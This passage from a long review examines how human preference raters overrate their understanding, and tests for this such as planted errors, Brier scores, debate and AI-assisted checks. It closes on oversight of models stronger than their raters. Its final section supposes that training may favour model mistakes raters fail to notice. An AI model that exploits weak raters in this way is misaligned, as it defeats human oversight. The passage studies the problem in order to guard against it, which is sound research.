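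Raters who overrate their understanding can easily pass a consistency check. If someone picks one side of a comparison with probability $p$ each time, they repeat their choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, as expected if they picked their usual side 80% of the time. But the formula gives the same result whether the usual side is right or wrong. A rater who picks the wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat the choice about 90% of the time, and so will look more reliable than a chemist who picks the right answer 80% of the time.

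The same study found that people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The difference could be chance because there were so few comparisons. Even so, the researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models. If raters who overrate their understanding also tend to state strong preferences, this filter would keep their mistakes and discard some of the cautious raters' labels.

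Repeats are still worth including because they are cheap and catch people who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, so that each rater sees 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined the temporal and order tests by showing people the same pair of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed. It also included pairs of identical responses to catch people who reported differences that weren't there.

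Some methods estimate reliability without repeating any comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has a true preference, and uses the pattern of labels to infer that preference and how often each rater reports it. This can identify a careless rater among careful ones, but if most of the pool shares a mistake, the method can rate an expert who avoids it as less reliable.

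### The flipped harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped when they excluded the inconsistent raters. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. The raters did not compare pairs of answers, so their ratings are not preference labels.

The figure also seems too high. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. When the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, 17 verdicts flipped, or 11.3% of the prompts, according to their appendix. Another 11 flipped when the panels came only from the *less* consistent half. The published 18.7% apparently combines the two counts. Similarly, the reported 13.2-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about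 half as much.

The measure of inconsistency has a further problem. No one in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so the measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as harm to children, with how much they vary in random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who gives every prompt about children a 95 would look consistent, while one who distinguishes a safety question from a dangerous request would look less so. The measure may therefore favour raters who judge by topic, which is itself a surface cue.

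### What a rater's behaviour gives away

Developers can also study how raters work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, and raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers. Going back and forth may be a sign of indecision, or the rater may be the only one who has noticed a problem. The study doesn't show which, because it compared reading with agreement and not with correctness.

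*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) has a better way to check behaviour against results. It analyses six months of logs from an accounting system in which a model categorises each transaction and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it. The logs contain 541,621 reviews by 483 people, who left 71% of the model's predictions unchanged. A correction "survives" if no other reviewer later overturns it.

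Sinha and Pandey gave each pairing of a reviewer and a client business a behaviour score. The score is higher for moderate review times, few changes to one's own decisions, and long runs of the same decision. A high score did not reliably indicate good corrections. Among pairings with few self-revisions, those they call experts averaged 70.1, and their corrections survived 99.2% of the time. Those they call overconfident averaged 76.2, but their corrections survived only 5.2% of the time.

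The gap in survival looks large partly because Sinha and Pandey used survival to define the groups. They classed the 1,211 pairings with a survival rate of at least 85% as experts and the 577 below it as overconfident. Across the whole system, 98.4% of corrections survived, so the overconfident group must have made only a small fraction of all corrections. A bookkeeper whose only correction for a client was overturned would have a survival rate of zero and count as overconfident.

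This could also explain why the overconfident group scored higher on behaviour. Someone who confirms 50 predictions in a row gets the maximum score for long runs but makes few corrections, so their survival rate depends on a few cases. They may be overconfident, or they may just be confirming predictions without checking them, and Sinha and Pandey never asked anyone how confident they were.

The biggest gap for oversight is that survival covers only corrections, so confirming a wrong prediction doesn't lower a reviewer's survival rate. A wrong correction can also survive because nobody rechecked it or because the next reviewer shares the mistake. Both authors work for Docyt, the company that provides the system, and no outside group has repeated the analysis. Still, their main warning is sensible. A fast reviewer who never changes their mind may be an expert or may not know what they are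 missing, and the logs look the same until someone checks the work. Seniority doesn't help much either, since survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth, though rates this close to 100% leave little room to show improvement.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing rater state by looking for changes in labels over time. If stress or distressing material affects raters, their labels should drift during a session, shift more on sensitive topics, or change together across raters after an event such as a new rubric. Timestamps and rater IDs would be enough to check for this, but developers rarely publish them. Outsiders can still run the part of the audit that tests models. They give a model 200 prompts, from grief to neutral factual questions, at least five times each, and measure features such as how early the reply validates the user's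 feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that finding the predicted pattern wouldn't show that stressed raters had caused it, and they haven't yet collected any data.

Comparing a rater's choices across topics may be more useful for detecting overrated understanding than looking for drift, because someone who wrongly thinks they understand salt in the morning probably still thinks so in the afternoon. If a rater picks the longer answer in 55% of comparisons about cooking but 85% of those about chemistry, the developer has a reason to check that rater's knowledge of chemistry. Longer answers might be better in chemistry, though, so the developer still needs to know which answers are right.

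### Asking raters how sure they are

Once a developer has some comparisons with known right answers, it can ask raters how sure they are of each choice and calculate a Brier score, as Fernandes and colleagues did for people solving logic problems. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a rater says "90% sure" on ten comparisons and gets six right. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each right choice and 0.9², or 0.81, for each wrong one, so the average penalty is 0.33. It would have been 0.24 if the rater had said 60% each time. Even saying 50% each time, the same as claiming no knowledge, would have lowered it to 0.25.

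In general, a rater who is right with probability $p$ and reports confidence $q$ can expect a penalty of

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration, here (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. It is zero only when the rater reports their true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

People don't always respond to such rules as the mathematics predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a common version in which the score sets a person's chance of winning a prize. Telling participants more about the incentives made their reports less truthful and pulled them towards the middle of the scale. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% consistently told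 the truth. People were most truthful when they weren't shown the incentives in numbers. An overconfident rater who is 90% confident but reports 75% would look better calibrated than they are, so a developer who pays by such a rule should probably keep the explanation short.

A rater's score also depends on what counts as right. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained AI judges, partly with a Brier-based reward, to predict how people's preferences divide between two answers. But if a developer scored human raters the same way, a rater who was confident that the popular wrong answer was better would score well.

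Even experts' confidence may be a poor predictor of whether their ratings are correct. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 when their ratings were correct and 3.46 when they were incorrect. Their familiarity with the subject didn't predict correctness either (a correlation of 0.013). By contrast, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, except that unskilled annotators overestimated themselves. Developers should therefore measure how well confidence predicts correctness in their own pool, separately for each subject. Gadiraju and colleagues proposed using self-assessments to select crowd workers for a task, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

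A good Brier score still doesn't show that a rater understands the subject, because they may simply know how often their shortcuts work.

### Planting errors in answers

A more direct test is to put a known error into an otherwise good answer and measure the share of raters who miss it, which is the false acceptance rate. For example, the developer could take a correct explanation of why salt melts ice and replace one sentence with the false claim that dissolving salt releases heat.

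*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a test of this kind at OpenAI, using contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, they checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did.

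These reviewers could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Yet McAleese and colleagues read the reviews and found that some reviewers clearly lacked knowledge they needed, for example of a particular Python library. Those reviewers may well have overrated their understanding. They may also have thought that declining would count against them, and nobody asked how well they thought they understood the code. McAleese and colleagues attributed more of the gap to short reviews than to missing knowledge.

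They also used their critics to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless". This confirms that real raters had approved wrong answers, but calculating a false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many wrong answers those raters had caught.

Specialists miss planted errors too. *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent its reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine on average, depending on the paper.

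Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting inserted bugs than naturally occurring ones, but a rater had already caught the natural bugs they used. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found the opposite with automated checks on database queries. Some checks stopped every planted error of their kind, and others stopped 70–90%, but the system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. A developer should therefore mix planted errors with real ones that specialists have found.

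The database study also shows why raters need to see unaltered answers. Its checks had already stopped at least a third of the answers without planted errors. A rater who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the developer has to compare raters' rejection rates for flawed and sound answers. The test is more precise for a pool than for one rater. If a rater misses 30% of 20 planted errors, the margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points.

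### Questions that require understanding

Because a rater can miss an error through haste or catch one by luck, the developer can test understanding by hiding both answers and asking a question that neither addressed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a format that would suit this test. People see a model's answer to one question, predict its answer to a changed version, say how confident they are, and explain their prediction in one to three sentences. The study tests whether people can predict the model, but the same steps work for testing whether they understand a subject.

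The best questions have different answers under the true explanation and a tempting false one. After the comparison about salt, the developer could ask, "When you stir salt into crushed ice, does the mixture get warmer or colder?" It gets colder, which is how old-fashioned ice cream makers work. A rater who believes that salt melts ice by releasing heat will probably say warmer. Asking for the freezing point of water wouldn't distinguish that rater from one who knows the true explanation.

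To turn this into a test for overrated understanding, the developer should ask raters to predict how many of, say, ten such questions they will get right. A rater who predicts eight and gets four has overrated what they know. The prediction and the result are in the same units, which avoids the vagueness of a 7-point scale. But ten questions give a noisy result, and a few unfairly hard ones could make everybody look overconfident. The developer should try the questions on specialists first.

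### The missing experiment

None of these tests shows whether overrating one's understanding leads to bad labels. Finding out takes an experiment in which working raters, with their usual tools, time limits and pay, judge pairs of answers where one answer has a known error. The wrong answer should be longer and more technical in half the pairs, and the right answer should be in the other half. Otherwise a rater who always picks the longer answer could seem knowledgeable.

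Raters would first choose the better answer in each pair and rate how well they understood its subject. The researchers would then randomly assign them to two groups. One group would explain some of the subjects without seeing the answers. The other would copy out an unrelated text of similar length, to control for the drop in ratings that comes from rating oneself twice. Both groups would then rate their understanding and choose between the answers again. Finally, everyone would take the same test on the subjects, so the researchers could compare each group's self-ratings with its scores.

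As in Meyers and colleagues' experiments, the effect of explaining on felt understanding is the difference between the two groups' average falls:

$$D = (\bar{U}_{before} - \bar{U}_{after})_{explain} - (\bar{U}_{before} - \bar{U}_{after})_{copy}$$

The same subtraction, with false acceptance rates in place of self-ratings, shows whether explaining made people approve fewer wrong answers.

To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

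$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.2$, that is about 390 people per group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the experiment could detect a difference of 0.22 points, close to the quarter of a point that explaining added in those experiments. If changes in individual false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it could detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Some people will probably quit when asked to explain something, as they seem to have done in those experiments. If a quarter quit, the researchers would need to recruit about 520 per group, and they should pay people to finish.

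If raters lower their self-ratings but don't change their labels, that would suggest they had been relying on surface cues. Labels may also stay the same because some raters refuse to change a choice they have already made, so the second round should include a few new pairs on the same subjects.

The first round of labels would answer a question that the random assignment can't. Raters who overrate their understanding often also know less, and either could cause mistakes. Researchers could predict each rater's false acceptance rate from felt and demonstrated understanding together:

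$$\text{false acceptance} = a + b \times \text{felt} + c \times \text{demonstrated}$$

If $b$ is positive, then among equally knowledgeable raters, those who think they know more approve more wrong answers. If $b$ is close to zero, the problem is mostly ignorance, and hiring raters who know the subject would help more than correcting how well raters think they understand it. Because the test of understanding will be imperfect, felt understanding will partly reflect real knowledge that the test missed. This would push $b$ downwards, making a positive result more convincing and a null result harder to interpret.

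## Rating procedures that may reduce it

A developer who changes how raters work may get any of three results. Raters may feel that they understand less, their confidence may match their accuracy better, or they may choose the better answer more often. One can happen without the others. The salt rater might lower their self-rating or their stated confidence and still choose the wrong answer. Or they might choose the right answer because the interface showed them a page from a chemistry textbook, and still feel as knowledgeable as before.

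Only more accurate labels improve the training data directly. Better calibration helps if the developer uses raters' confidence, for example to decide which comparisons a specialist should see. Lowering raters' sense of how well they understand something is useful only if it leads to more accurate labels or better calibration.

### Asking people to explain what they have read

In their later experiments on jargon, Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of making readers notice the gaps in an explanation. In Study 3A, 1,026 people each read and rated two explanations, one with jargon and one without. After rating each one, they spent at least 30 seconds answering a follow-up question, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, and then rated the explanation again. Half the participants read circular explanations, which didn't contain the answer, and half read complete ones,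 which did. The table shows average satisfaction on the 7-point scale, calculated from the published statistical models.

| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Asking the question cut the advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations from 0.96 to 0.54 points, which might help a rater comparing two empty answers. But among explanations with jargon, satisfaction fell by about as much for complete ones (0.21) as for circular ones (0.23), so the gap between a good technical explanation and an empty one hardly changed. The fall for complete explanations gives some support to the worry that explaining makes raters doubt correct answers too, although it was small and imprecisely estimated.

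In Study 3B, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of which contained jargon, and then wrote their own explanation of each topic. Afterwards, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled originals was 0.42 points lower, and their satisfaction with the plain ones was 0.13 points higher. Their predictions of how good other people would find their explanations also fell by 0.42 points for topics they had read about in jargon and rose by 0.17 for the others, so writing didn't simply make people more negative.

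Neither study had a group that rated the explanations twice without doing anything in between. In Study 3B, people gave their second ratings from memory, so high ratings might have drifted down and low ones up as people confused the texts. But that confusion should also have made the plain explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and it didn't, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the change in ratings.

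To test calibration in Study 4, Cruz and Lombrozo had another 421 people rate the explanations that 374 of the earlier participants had written, then compared those ratings with the writers' own predictions. In 78% of the cases where people had read jargon, they didn't reproduce any. In those cases, the predictions they made before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings they received (a correlation of 0.06). For predictions made after writing, the correlation was 0.16.

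That improvement was statistically significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ratings. The preregistered prediction, that jargon would make people overestimate their explanations, failed. People underestimated them on average. The judges were also laypeople, and they gave clearly higher ratings to explanations that had kept the jargon, even though it came from a circular original. A well-calibrated writer in this study could predict how other laypeople would rate an explanation, but might not know whether it was right.

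These experiments provide good evidence that explaining lowers satisfaction with empty jargon, and weak evidence that it improves calibration. No participant chose between two answers, so the experiments didn't test preference labels.

### When raters should write

Developers who want raters to explain something have to decide when to ask. Many already ask for written reasons after the rater has chosen. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of preference labels, the average justification is four sentences, or about 100 words. At 25 words a minute, writing that would take four minutes, which may be longer than the rater spent choosing.

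Raters can invent such reasons afterwards, as some of Wu's participants did when they praised answers they had rejected. Words related to complexity appear in only 0.6% of the HelpSteer2 justifications, which its creators took as a sign that complexity barely affects people's preferences. But a rater impressed by technical vocabulary would probably write that the answer was accurate or detailed. Developers also have to check that the reasons are genuine. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required written reasons for 28% of its preference labels and audited them for copied text and suspected AI writing. It removed more than 350 people who had repeatedly failed its various quality checks.

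Raters can avoid this problem by writing their own explanation before they see the answers, because they don't yet have a choice to defend. The salt rater would write two sentences on how salt melts ice, and only then read answers A and B. Judging by what Cruz and Lombrozo paid, people in Study 4 needed about five minutes to read and rate four explanations, and people in Study 3B needed about eight to do that, write four of their own and rate everything again, which is roughly 45 extra seconds per topic.

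The drawback is that raters may become attached to what they wrote. A rater who first writes "salt gives off heat" could favour answer B because it agrees with them. Asking raters to mark the step they are least sure of might reduce this by giving them something to check when the answers appear. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels.

A quicker option is to have raters explain one thing at the start of a session. Five minutes of this would take up about 4% of a two-hour session. The replications found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things, so the effect could carry over to the rest of the session. Iwatani, Honda and colleagues found in *Reducing the illusion of explanatory depth* that telling people about their illusion and then giving them objective knowledge made their decisions less biased, though the knowledge may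 account for most of that improvement.

A warm-up could also lower raters' confidence indiscriminately, and people who lower their self-ratings often keep the same opinions. It would make sense for the warm-up to use a topic from that day's work and show raters what they got wrong, since the online workers in Chromik's study mostly lowered their self-ratings only after seeing their results.

### Letting raters say they cannot tell

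An option to abstain works only if raters recognise when they don't know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that raters can partly do this. Participants read a debate between two AI models about an unfamiliar scientific or technological claim, picked a side and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of their judgements were correct. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total.

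A developer who kept only the confident judgements would lose almost three-quarters of the data. Going by these figures, about 56% of the discarded judgements were correct, so it would be better to give them less weight than to delete them. Carro and colleagues applied the cut-off after people had answered. If people could have skipped questions, some would have done so to save effort.

The way developers score raters can discourage them from admitting that they can't judge an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online raters check whether single sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. The raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid it, and the researchers counted it as a mistake. This scoring is reasonable for comparing methods in a study, but a developer who paid raters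 by it would give them an incentive to guess when they were unsure.

Abstention could also leave the hardest questions without labels. The reward model will still score answers to those questions, using whatever it learned from easier ones. If longer answers are better in cooking, and few raters label chemistry answers, it may reward length in chemistry too. Comparisons marked "cannot tell" should therefore go to someone else. The developer could also ask for a guess after each abstention and store it separately. If raters use the option well, these guesses should be right less often than their ordinary choices on comparisons with known answers.

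### Splitting an answer into parts

Judging each part of an answer separately should stop raters from trusting its explanation of a mechanism just because they have checked one of its facts. However, this takes longer, and the answer has to be divided into the right parts.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two rating methods with 51 practising lawyers. The researchers had a language model answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and completeness. The lawyers compared answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each answer against criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

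The paired comparisons favoured the better level 66.9% of the time, and the scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took 4.7, so comparing only two answers by scoring each would take more than nine minutes.

The comparisons may have done better partly because the better answers were longer. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, they estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share of the advantage, the comparisons' result falls from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the result for scoring. This adjustment is somewhat unfair to the comparisons, since length may also have affected the scores, and a careful legal answer often needs more words. But the comparisons may be faster because lawyers used length as a surface cue.

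The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show which method catches more false statements. The two answers also received the same points in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, so many of the criteria were uninformative. Raters of explanations might do better to check the one or two claims on which the whole answer depends. In the wrong salt answer, that is the claim that dissolving salt releases heat.

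### Sources and search

Checking a claim usually requires looking something up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people to test whether links to sources help. Each person answered eight hard two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both, and some with neither.

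| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 58 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 64 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 79 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 82 |

Showing people sources without an explanation lowered the false acceptance rate by ten points and added about 20 seconds per question. But people also became more confident when Theta was wrong. A developer who judged this procedure by whether it made people more modest would reject it, even though it improved their answers.

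The false acceptance rates are high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links that AI systems provide. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked a link and 24% of the time if they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even after opening a source, participants accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

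Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictions, and other differences between the questions may explain the gap, but highlighting contradictions for raters looks worth trying. It wouldn't help with false explanations that are consistent.

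Having raters do more research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to evaluate GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers knew the model was right most of the time and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

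Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may treat support for one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. The list of questions may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. That group is too small for firm conclusions, but its result suggests that raters might do some of their research before they read the answers.

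### What an AI assistant should show

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences on which their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. The most useful kind showed raters the search results and word-for-word quotes that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without any, which is not a clear difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

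An assistant can help or mislead raters depending on how much of its opinion they see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers labelled texts with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make raters faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The tasks were subjective, so this shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer might take the higher confidence as a sign that raters had learned something, when they may only have been agreeing with the model.

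The benefit of showing quotes also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full opinion were less accurate than those with no help. Some of the weaker raters may have left by then, but practice looks at least as valuable as the assistant.

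### Deciding who should rate what

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to divide the work between the AI and people. The AI rated 1,918 sentences by itself with 87.7% accuracy, while majority votes of unassisted people reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate, at 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them the quotes as well raised it to 91.3%.

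This is a good result, but about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes went unchecked because they were in sentences where the AI was confident. The other 111 or so were among the 280 sentences that people saw. A developer who uses the AI's confidence to decide what people check should also send them a random sample of the confident cases. The same applies when using a rater's confidence, because raters who overrate their understanding are the least likely to ask for help.

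Jain's raters weren't specialists, who cost much more. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so a two-minute comparison cost about $4 to $32. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their field, but this again depends on their knowing where their field ends. It is safer if the developer also routes comparisons by subject. The developer can test each specialist on planted errors in a subject before sending them difficult comparisons in that subject.

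### Critique and debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. McAleese's AI critics are a one-sided version of debate, and they caught more bugs than people did. According to Jain and colleagues, a person working with such a critic didn't outperform the critic alone.

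Carro and colleagues' experiments, with 507 human judges in total, are among the largest so far. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each with three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had about 600 words to read, which takes about two and a half minutes. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one side, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

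The main debate group began unusually low, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. The percentages fit groups of 92, 127 and 105 people, and combining all three gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of reading a debate. That is a real improvement, but people were still wrong about four times out of ten. The main debate group's final accuracy also differed from the single-adviser group's by less than the margin of error.

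Discussion among judges after the debate did not help, but voting did. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate decisions, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were less confident beforehand also seemed to gain slightly more, which would be a reason to do a warm-up first, but that difference could easily be chance.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor misled them, possibly because they ignored both. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with similar beliefs reached 78.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way of producing training rewards,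 but it uses AI judges, so it doesn't show whether the method works with human raters.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could ask GPT-3.5 about four hard questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but they made people more accurate when the model was wrong, much as Palod's for-and-against explanations may have done. However, people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). The model was right three times out of four, so people who confidently agreed with it usually scored well. A developer who chose procedures by calibration alone would have rejected the arguments, even though they helped people catch more of the model's mistakes.

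### A protocol for a coding question

Suppose the prompt contains a program that crashes when two people log in at once. The program keeps a list of users in a file, and each login reads the file, adds a name and writes the whole file back. Answer A explains briefly that the second login sometimes reads the file while the first is still writing it, so the program fails on incomplete data. It adds a lock that makes the second login wait. Answer B is longer. It says a "race condition" "exhausts the thread pool" until the server runs out of memory, and it adds a short random delay before each login.

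There is a race condition, but B gets the mechanism wrong. Its delay only makes the crash rarer, because two logins overlap less often.

| Step | What the rater does | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain | Reads the program, writes two sentences on what happens when logins overlap, and marks the least certain step | 2 |
| Check | Reads both answers with their main claims listed beside the relevant code and error log, but no AI verdict | 4 |
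| Test | Runs a script that makes two logins at once, 1,000 times | 3 |
| Choose | Picks an answer and gives a confidence, or chooses "cannot tell" | 1 |

The test works because the two explanations imply different results. If B is right, memory use should climb until the server fails. If A is right, memory use should stay level and the error message should mention incomplete data. The rater then runs the script on each corrected program. A's should complete all 1,000 attempts without crashing, while B's should still crash occasionally. A rater doesn't need to be an expert to read these results, though somebody has to write the script and choose what to measure.

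Two raters do this independently. If they disagree, or either chooses "cannot tell", the comparison goes to a specialist in this kind of programming. The specialist decides first, then reads a short AI argument for each answer and may revise the decision. The developer stores both versions of the decision to see whether the arguments help. A random 5% of the comparisons on which both raters were confident also go to the specialist, because two people can make the same mistake.

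If an ordinary comparison takes three minutes and one task in five needs this protocol, the average rises to 4.4 minutes, about 47% more rater time, plus the cost of the specialist. The developer can check whether the protocol is worth this by comparing it with the usual interface in a randomised test with planted errors. Both groups should have ten minutes for these questions, since extra time alone might improve the labels. A third group should use the protocol without the written explanation. If this group does just as well, the developer can drop that step and save two minutes per comparison, even if writing the explanation made raters feel less sure.

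## What it means for overseeing models that know more than their raters

The checks on the crashing program work because a rater can read the whole program in a couple of minutes. A stronger model might redesign the login system across a hundred files and explain the new design as clearly as answer A explained the lock. In ten minutes, the rater could read only a few of them. The rater can check a smaller share of the work, but because the explanation is just as easy to follow, they may still feel they have checked it.

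### What an approval is worth as models improve

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which changes how likely an answer is to be right given a rater's verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater accepts 85% of right answers from each of two models, but accepts twice as large a share of the stronger model's wrong answers as of the weaker model's because they are harder to spot.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
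| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong answers the rater accepts | 40% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 76% | 95.3% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 73% | 7% |

The answers this rater accepts are right far more often with the stronger model because 95% of its answers were right before anyone looked. The rater's approval now adds almost nothing, whereas with the weaker model it raised the chance that an answer was right from 60% to 76%. If the rater later learned how their approvals had turned out, they would probably still conclude that they had become a better judge. Their rejections have become worse than useless, since 93% of the rejected answers are right, and a developer who trained on them would mostly be penalising the model for being correct.

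If the stronger model's remaining mistakes are minor, people could reasonably use its answers unchecked. But if some are serious, or if training has favoured mistakes that raters don't notice, a check that passes 80% of wrong answers offers little protection, even if the record of approved answers looks good.

Only parts of this account rest on measurements. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model's training, but that training barely made the model more accurate, so their result is weak evidence of what happens when models do become more capable. The claim that false acceptance rises with capability, while felt understanding stays high, is an inference. Testing it would require giving the same raters successive models' answers to the same questions and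 measuring both felt and demonstrated understanding each time. The results could contradict the claim, because a stronger model might write clearer explanations or point out its own weakest step.

### When the grader is wrong

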